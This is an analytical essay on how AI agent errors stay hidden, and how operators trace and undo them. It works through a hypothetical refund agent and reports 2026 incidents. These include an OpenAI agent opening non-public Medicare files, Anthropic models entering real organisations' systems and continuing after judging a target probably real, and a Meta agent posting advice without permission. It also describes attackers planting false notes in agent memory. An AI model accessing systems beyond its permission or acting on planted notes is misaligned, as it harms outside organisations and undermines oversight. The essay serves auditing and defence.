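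The summary must leave out anything that the restore has made untrue. If the agent created a return label in the abandoned attempt and the restore deleted it, a note that the label was created would cause a new error. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points in simulated environments, where a restore does reset the world. Wang and colleagues traced the causes of 95 failed runs and judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them.

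All of this assumes that someone notices the error during the run. When the retailer opens a parcel on day 30 and finds a brick, a checkpoint from day 0 contains only the agent's conversation with the customer, which doesn't help recover the money.

### Why undoing costs more later

People and agents keep working while an outcome is pending. Suppose the retailer's system records a wrong refund as a successful return and raises the customer's trust rating. The agent then grants the same customer a second refund without asking for a photograph, and a marketing program sends them a voucher. To undo the first refund properly, the retailer has to reconsider the trust rating, the second refund and the voucher.

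The number of actions the retailer must examine depends on how quickly later actions build on the wrong one. If one new action builds on it every ten days, the retailer has 1 + t/10 actions to examine after t days. If new actions also build on each of the later actions at the same average rate, the expected number is e^(t/10).

| Days until the error is discovered | Actions to examine, if only the first attracts others | Actions to examine, if all of them do |
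|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 4 | 20 |
| 60 | 7 | 400 |

If examining and correcting each action costs $10, undoing the error costs about $11 after a day. After 30 days, it costs $40 if the chain of later actions grows at the slower rate and $200, as much as the refund, if it grows at the faster one. Real chains will not keep growing this way, because most refunds lead to no further actions. Code is more likely to follow the faster pattern, because programmers build functions on top of other functions.

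The retailer may also recover less the longer it waits. If it could reclaim 80% of wrong refunds after one day but only 40% after 30 days, the expected recovery would fall from $160 to $80 per refund. Undoing the error on day 30 would then gain the retailer $40 after paying for $40 of corrections, compared with about $149 on day one.

Correcting the first record doesn't automatically correct anything derived from it. Ding and colleagues found that when systems replace a stored fact, they rarely re-examine the summaries, learned procedures or commitments based on the old one. The retailer might mark the refund as wrong, but its agent might still treat the customer as trustworthy because it reads a summary written two weeks earlier.

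Chang and Geng address this with their record of dependencies, which a system can follow from a wrong action to everything that relied on it. In the example, the system would follow the record from the refund to the trust rating, and then to the second refund and the voucher. But it can follow only links it recorded at the time. If the marketing program's use of the trust rating had not been recorded, the voucher would stay valid.

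## Which errors surface only after every check has passed, and can they be traced?

No one can undo a wrong action until someone discovers it. Four cases from 2026 show how long it can take to discover one, even for the companies that build the models.

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Disclosure | Cause of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | To the government on 10 September, to the public on 24 September | Unread evidence, then late notice |
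| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Unread evidence |
| Anthropic model enters another outside system | January | August | 9 September | Unread evidence |
| Meta agent's advice exposes internal data | Day not public | About two hours after the exposure began | By 18 March | Little lag |

OpenAI's agent was an experimental model in an internal training and evaluation run. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The portal holds statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records.

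The outcome came quickly in this case, as the agent had the files the same morning, but nobody at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI began to review its past runs after other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the government 29 days later. The email went to a public inbox, where staff saw it after almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

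Anthropic's models were doing security exercises that required them to find hidden data on simulated systems, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and identified three incidents the next day. In the most serious one, the model had concluded that its target was probably real and carried on, so someone reading the transcript could have found the problem months earlier. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

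At Meta, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the advice and exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. ITPro reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* nearly two. Meta may have caught it quickly because the data was on its own systems.

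These cases probably understate how long errors stay hidden, because the list can't include an error from January that nobody has found yet.

### Five kinds of error that escape

The retailer's gate could work as designed and still let errors through, because some harm is the sum of actions that the rules allow. Suppose the retailer lets its agent refund items worth up to $15 without asking for them back, because the postage would cost too much. Each account may receive five such refunds a month. A group that controls 200 accounts can then take $15,000 a month (200 × 5 × $15) in refunds that all comply with the policy.

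Adding up refunds per order or per account wouldn't reveal this, but adding them up by delivery address might, unless the group uses many addresses. The retailer could total refunds by any combination of account, address, card, device, product and week, which gives 63 possibilities (2⁶ − 1), but each would need its own limit and would produce its own false alarms. The retailer may therefore notice the loss only in a total for which nobody set a limit, such as the annual cost of refunds.

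An agent that keeps notes between conversations can also write a false one and act on it much later. Suppose a manufacturer recalls one model of coffee machine and tells owners to throw it away. The agent correctly refunds these customers without asking for the machine, then writes itself the note "refund coffee machines without return". The recall ends, but the agent keeps applying the note to every coffee machine. At five refunds a day and $200 each, this costs the retailer $90,000 in 90 days.

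A gate that checks these refunds against the agent's notes would approve them all. The 30-day rule wouldn't catch them either, because the retailer counts a parcel as missing only if it expected one. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering an agent's current input can't repair such errors, because the false information is already stored. A summary written months ago may override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. An attacker can exploit this by planting a false note in an ordinary conversation that the agent acts on long afterwards.

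A wrong refusal goes unnoticed because nobody sees what would have happened if the agent had granted the refund. Suppose the agent refuses 60 requests a day, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten customers complain. If the retailer counts only complaints, it will estimate the error rate at 3% instead of 17%. This is the bias from missing labels described earlier, and waiting doesn't reduce it. A person who reread three randomly chosen refusals a day would come across a wrong one about every two days, but would recognise it only if the conversation contained enough evidence that the customer was entitled to a refund.

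Sometimes the people harmed are outside the system that the operator monitors. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic could have checked its transcripts, and the organisations could have inspected their own systems, but neither had a reason to look. The refund agent might also print one customer's home address on another customer's return label. The customer who gets the label may not mention it, and the customer whose address was printed never finds out.

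Harm can also occur outside the monitored system when a person carries out the last step. The Meta agent only posted advice on a forum, and an employee then exposed the data. A gate that checked the agent's own access to data would have had nothing to block. It would have needed a rule against posting without permission, or some way to judge the advice.

Finally, a monitor may perfectly enforce a rule that leaves out what matters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the instructions for the exercises told the models they had no internet access, but didn't limit where they could look for the hidden data. A monitor that enforced only these instructions would have had no rule against entering a real company's systems. Presumably nobody wrote one because everyone believed the network was closed.

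Gifts could cause a similar problem for the retailer. Its policy requires the agent to refund the original payment method, so if someone returns a gift, the money goes to the person who bought it. The monitor reports "satisfied" even though the person who returned the gift gets nothing.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Suppose a stocktake at the end of June shows that hundreds of coffee machines are missing. The retailer could trace them as follows.

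1. Link the effect to an action. Order numbers connect each missing machine to a refund, and the refund to a run.
2. Collect what the agent had when it acted: the conversation, the tool results, the version of the policy and the model, and every stored note that it read.
3. Find the origin of each note. The note about coffee machines came from a conversation on 3 March about a recalled machine.
4. Test the suspected cause by replaying the decision with and without the note. If the agent skips the return in 20 of 20 replays with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note is very probably the cause.
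5. Find every other run that read the note, whatever the agent did in it.
6. Correct the note and anything derived from it, then decide for each affected customer whether a compensating action is worthwhile.

Investigators should search for the cause as well as the symptom. A search for coffee machines refunded without a return would find the 450 wrong refunds and the legitimate ones from the recall. But it would miss cases where a customer asked for an exchange and the agent told them to throw away a machine that the retailer could have resold. A search for all runs in which the agent read the note would find those cases, along with some runs that the note didn't affect.

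The trail is most likely to break at the third step. Ding and colleagues argue that systems should preserve the "provenance" of each stored item, meaning its source, its date and any later changes. They also argue that systems should be able to trace each outside commitment, such as a purchase, back to the stored information that authorised it. An agent that condenses its notes to save space may lose the provenance. The sentence about coffee machines could survive without its date or the order number, and nobody could then tell that it came from a recall.

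Replaying a decision has limits too. The supplier may have withdrawn the model version that made it, and a newer version may respond differently to the same note. A language model can also give different answers to identical input, so the example uses 20 replays for each condition. Even a convincing replay shows only why the agent skipped the return, not which customers would have sent their machine back if the agent had asked.

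Someone outside the company may also have to judge whether an action was wrong. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the findings of OpenAI's review, which identified activity at three other Australian agencies. At Victoria's health department, agents retrieved settings and summary statistics from a reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how far this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system. Reading more of OpenAI's own records wouldn't settle the question.

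The first account of an error can contain errors too, and other people may rely on it. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to Information Age, a briefing for the responsible minister eight days later repeated this and described the incident as "low impact". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. Anyone correcting the email would therefore also have to correct the briefing, just as the retailer has to correct whatever its agent derived from the note.

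### Searching for other actions with the same cause

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how easy they are to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained the incident from January, in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

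The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the search. If the search misses each incident with probability p, it finds all four with probability (1 − p)⁴. That probability is still about 5% when p is 53%, so the result alone can't rule out that the search misses half of all such incidents. The test is also easier than the real task, because the people who designed the search already knew what these four looked like.

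The retailer could test its own search the same way, with more cases. It could set aside 60 refunds it already knows to be wrong because of the note, and have someone who hasn't seen them design the search. If the search found all 60, the retailer could be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than about 5% of similar cases. It could still miss errors that look different from these 60.

### Can software identify the responsible step?

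Tracing an error through a long trajectory takes people a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Their main test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. According to Wang and colleagues, 58 runs come from a team that people designed and 126 from teams that software assembled for each question. People labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

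When the benchmark was introduced in 2025, the best reported accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. An operator who acted on these verdicts would blame the wrong agent almost half the time. The step accuracy is not far above chance. A random guess would be right about 10% of the time in runs by assembled teams, which have a median of ten steps, and about 3% of the time in runs by the designed team, which have a median of about 32.

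Models trained for the task can do much better. AgentForesight, described earlier, scored 58% on outside runs. But it reads a run as it unfolds, while the 2025 methods read it afterwards, so the difference between 14% and 58% doesn't measure a year's progress.

Higher accuracy also means less if the labels are doubtful. In 37 of 88 labelled runs, Wang and colleagues found an error earlier than the step the human had labelled. Both answers may be right. Suppose the refund agent misreads an order number at step 3, and a checking agent approves the number at step 12. Correcting either step would have saved the run, so which one to identify depends on whether the aim is to prevent the misreading or to improve the checker.

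Some labels attribute the failure to an agent when the surrounding software failed. In 21 of the 25 crashed runs described earlier, where the software printed its own final answer, the label names a different agent from the one the content filter stopped. A method that matched every label would get a perfect score on these runs without identifying the crash.

Correctly tracing a failure may not be enough to prevent the next one. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found the fault in a plan or policy that an agent restored to an earlier state would follow again, so the operator would have to change that plan or policy. For most of the retailer's wrong refunds, there may be no faulty step to find. If a customer sends back a brick instead of the product, the agent may have made a reasonable decision at every step with the information it had. The useful finding is then that the retailer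 pays refunds before it inspects returns, a policy no agent chose.

### What an execution record proves

Tracing depends on a record that is complete and that nobody has changed. One common way to reveal changes is a hash, a short code computed from data in such a way that any alteration almost certainly produces a different code. Each entry in the record gets a hash that covers the event and the previous hash:

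hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eventₖ)

If someone later changes a $450 refund in entry 3 to $45, the third hash and every hash after it will change. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash will see that it no longer matches.

A more complete record also stores the rules that applied to the agent and the material needed to reconstruct the run. A program can then confirm that the rules permitted each action, that blocked actions had no effect and that the history is intact. This works only if every action passes through the software that keeps the record. If the agent has a second key to the payment system, it can make payments that never appear in the record, and all the hashes will still match.

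Such a record proves that an action was authorised, but not that it was right, so each of the retailer's ten wrong refunds a day could have a flawless record. The record would preserve the customer's claim exactly, even if the claim was false. It would also show that the agent read the note about coffee machines, but the retailer would still need replays to learn whether the note changed the decision.

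A good record doesn't help until somebody reads it. OpenAI and Anthropic both found their incidents in past runs, so the necessary records had survived. A stronger guarantee that nobody had altered those records wouldn't have helped the companies find the incidents sooner, but regular searches or a random audit of past runs might have.

### How long records must last

Once its log-retention requirement applies, the EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it could cover the lender from the opening section. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary refund agent.

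Whether six months is enough depends on the outcome delay. If the delay is exponentially distributed, as in the earlier examples, the share of errors that surface after day R is e^(−R/m), where m is the average delay in days. To still have the record when 95% of errors surface, an operator must keep each record for about three times the average delay.

| Average delay | Errors that surface after six months | Retention needed to cover 95% |
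|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.2% | 90 days |
| 60 days | 5% | 180 days |
| 180 days | 36% | 540 days |
| 365 days | 61% | 1,090 days |

Keeping records for six months is ample for the retailer's swapped parcels but too short for errors like the previous section's payments to the wrong card, which took 180 days on average to surface. A loan may default years after approval, and by then a lender that met the six-month minimum could have no record of why its system approved the loan. The Act arguably requires the lender to keep records for longer, because the period must suit the purpose.

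Stored notes mean that records must be kept even longer. Suppose the agent writes a false note, uses it for a refund 180 days later, and the retailer discovers the error 30 days after that. The refund record is then 30 days old, but the record of the conversation that produced the note is 210 days old. If the retailer deletes records after six months, it can still find the note but not the conversation. The retailer therefore needs to keep the record of a note's origin for as long as the agent can use the note, plus the time resulting errors might take to surface.

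Anthropic's fourth incident came close to this limit. It happened in January, and the company found it in August, when the transcript was six to eight months old. A company that deleted test transcripts after exactly six months could have lost the evidence.

Keeping everything for years is risky because customer conversations contain personal information that someone might steal or misuse. The retailer could delete the conversations sooner and keep only order numbers, dates, policy and model versions, and links between notes and actions. It could then still find other refunds affected by the same note, but it couldn't replay them or check what a customer had said.

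### Who has a reason to look

Reviewing old records costs money, and the benefit may go to someone else. Suppose the refund agent's mistakes cost people outside the company $50,000 a month, for example by exposing their addresses. A monthly review costs $5,000 and would prevent 80% of the harm. But only 5% of the harm leads to a successful claim against the retailer, so without a review the retailer pays $2,500 a month in compensation. The review would reduce this to $500, so the retailer would spend $5,000 to save $2,000, even though the review would prevent $40,000 of harm to other people.

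A duty to report what it finds can make the retailer even less willing to look. If it must compensate everyone whose case the review uncovers, looking costs $15,000 a month ($5,000 for the review and $10,000 for the remaining harm), compared with $2,500 for not looking.

Outside audits can change this calculation. Suppose an auditor examines a randomly chosen share a of months, uncovers all the harm and makes the retailer pay for it. Without its own review, the retailer can then expect to pay

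a × $50,000 + (1 − a) × $2,500

This exceeds $15,000 when a is above about 26%, so a retailer that cared only about money would start reviewing its own records if it expected an audit at least once every four months or so. Higher penalties for unreported harm would allow fewer audits.

The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which may matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their records and contacted organisations they had harmed, including two that had noticed nothing. But both companies started searching only after the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had been able to review the Medicare files for a month, and Anthropic's earliest incident was six months old.
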